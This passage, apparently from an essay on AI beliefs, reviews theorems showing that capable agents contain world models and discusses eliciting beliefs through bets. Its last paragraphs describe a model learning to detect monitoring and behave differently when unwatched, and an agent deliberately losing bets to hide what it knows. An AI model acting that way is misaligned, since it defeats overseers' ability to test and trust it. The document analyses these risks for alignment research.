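Smith and colleagues are therefore right that we need beliefs and desires to describe the strategy. But the table shows that a system can follow a strategy without anything inside it that distinguishes lies from honest answers. Beliefs could therefore be part of the best available description of a system even if every method of reading them from its internals failed.

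No real system could be such a table. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words, most of them nonsense, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anyone who kept questioning a table small enough to build would reach a question it couldn't answer. Smith and colleagues give a more realistic example, a chess program that searches through possible moves. It may often make discovered attacks, in which moving one piece exposes an attack by another. Nothing in the program represents that tactic, but an opponent can still learn to expect it. Smith and colleagues doubt that language models work in quite this way, but think that models that reason in internal numbers might come closer.

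### What capable agents have to track

Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that complete incoherence becomes less likely as models improve. Another reason to expect this is that several theorems show an agent can't do well in enough different situations without keeping track of how its environment works.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that keeps making good decisions when someone changes its environment. They measure its performance by its regret, which is the difference between its expected utility and the best it could have achieved. To see how good decisions can reveal what an agent has learned, suppose it scores a point for guessing whether a street will be wet. The street is normally wet with probability *p*, which an observer wants to find out. The observer tells the agent that conditions will be normal with probability *q*,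 and that otherwise a lorry will soak the street. The chance of a wet street is then

1 − *q* + *qp*

A good guesser switches from "wet" to "dry" when this falls below one half. If the agent switches at *q* = 0.625, the observer can infer that *p* must be 0.2 without asking the agent for the probability.

Changes of this kind also separate causes from correlations. A falling barometer often precedes rain, but turning the needle by hand doesn't bring any. An agent that still predicts the weather correctly after someone turns the needle must be acting as though the needle doesn't control the rain. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of the type they study, an agent with low regret under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Lower regret requires a more accurate model. The theorem covers only problems in which the agent's decision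 doesn't affect the environment, such as forecasting and diagnosis.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents that act on their surroundings. If an agent can reliably achieve goals that take many steps, an observer can use its choices to reconstruct how likely each action is to lead to each result. An agent that pursues only immediate results needn't have learned these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything around them.

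*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows when an agent needs memory, assuming only that it performs well on average. Suppose a robot stands at a closed door and has to bet on whether the room behind it is occupied. Depending on what the robot saw earlier, the chance that the room is occupied is either 80% or 20%, and both histories are equally common. A robot that remembers what it saw can be right 80% of the time, but one whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories has to bet the same way after both, so it will be right half the time. A robot that is right nearly 80% of the time must therefore have a memory that distinguishes them.

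### Why tracking the world is less than having a readable belief

Capable models therefore probably contain a good deal of information about the world, but an observer may still be unable to find out what a model believes. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" so broadly that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing one. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its model, or what the agent knows.

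The theorems also recover facts about the environment, which can differ from what the agent believes about it. Richens and colleagues contrast their result with Savage's theorem, which recovers the agent's own probabilities, however wrong. Their result uses the agent's successful choices to recover the true probabilities, at least approximately. Alignment researchers often need to know about false beliefs, such as a belief that a real network is simulated, and success elsewhere doesn't reveal those. Richens and colleagues can recover the agent's own view if they assume that it acts almost optimally given that view, but this assumption is much of what tests of belief in a language model are meant to establish.

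Even a perfect record of an agent's bets may not reveal its probabilities. Nayebi proves this for bets at even odds, where a robot should bet that a room is occupied whether the chance is 60% or 90%. His remedy is to let the agent choose repeatedly between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 5%, 15%, up to 95%. An agent that puts the event at 72% will prefer betting on it to entering seven of them, which gives an estimate of 70%. Smolin and Wilder's bets at several odds work on the same principle.

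An agent also needs to track only what its tasks reward it for tracking. A coding model may never keep track of who owns the data it handles if its training doesn't reward doing so. But if its training penalized shortcuts only when it was monitored, the model would score better by learning to tell when it was being monitored. Developers could thus unintentionally give the model a belief about monitoring, and the same training would reward it for behaving differently when it was not monitored.

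Greater capability should therefore make a model more likely to have stable beliefs about the subjects of its work. Those beliefs won't necessarily last beyond one conversation, because a capable agent should change its mind when it reads something new. Greater capability also won't stop a model from misleading us if it has a reason to. Nayebi's lotteries reveal a probability only if the agent is trying to win. An agent that preferred to hide what it knew could lose some of the bets on purpose, and the theorem would then no longer apply, because it covers only agents that do well.
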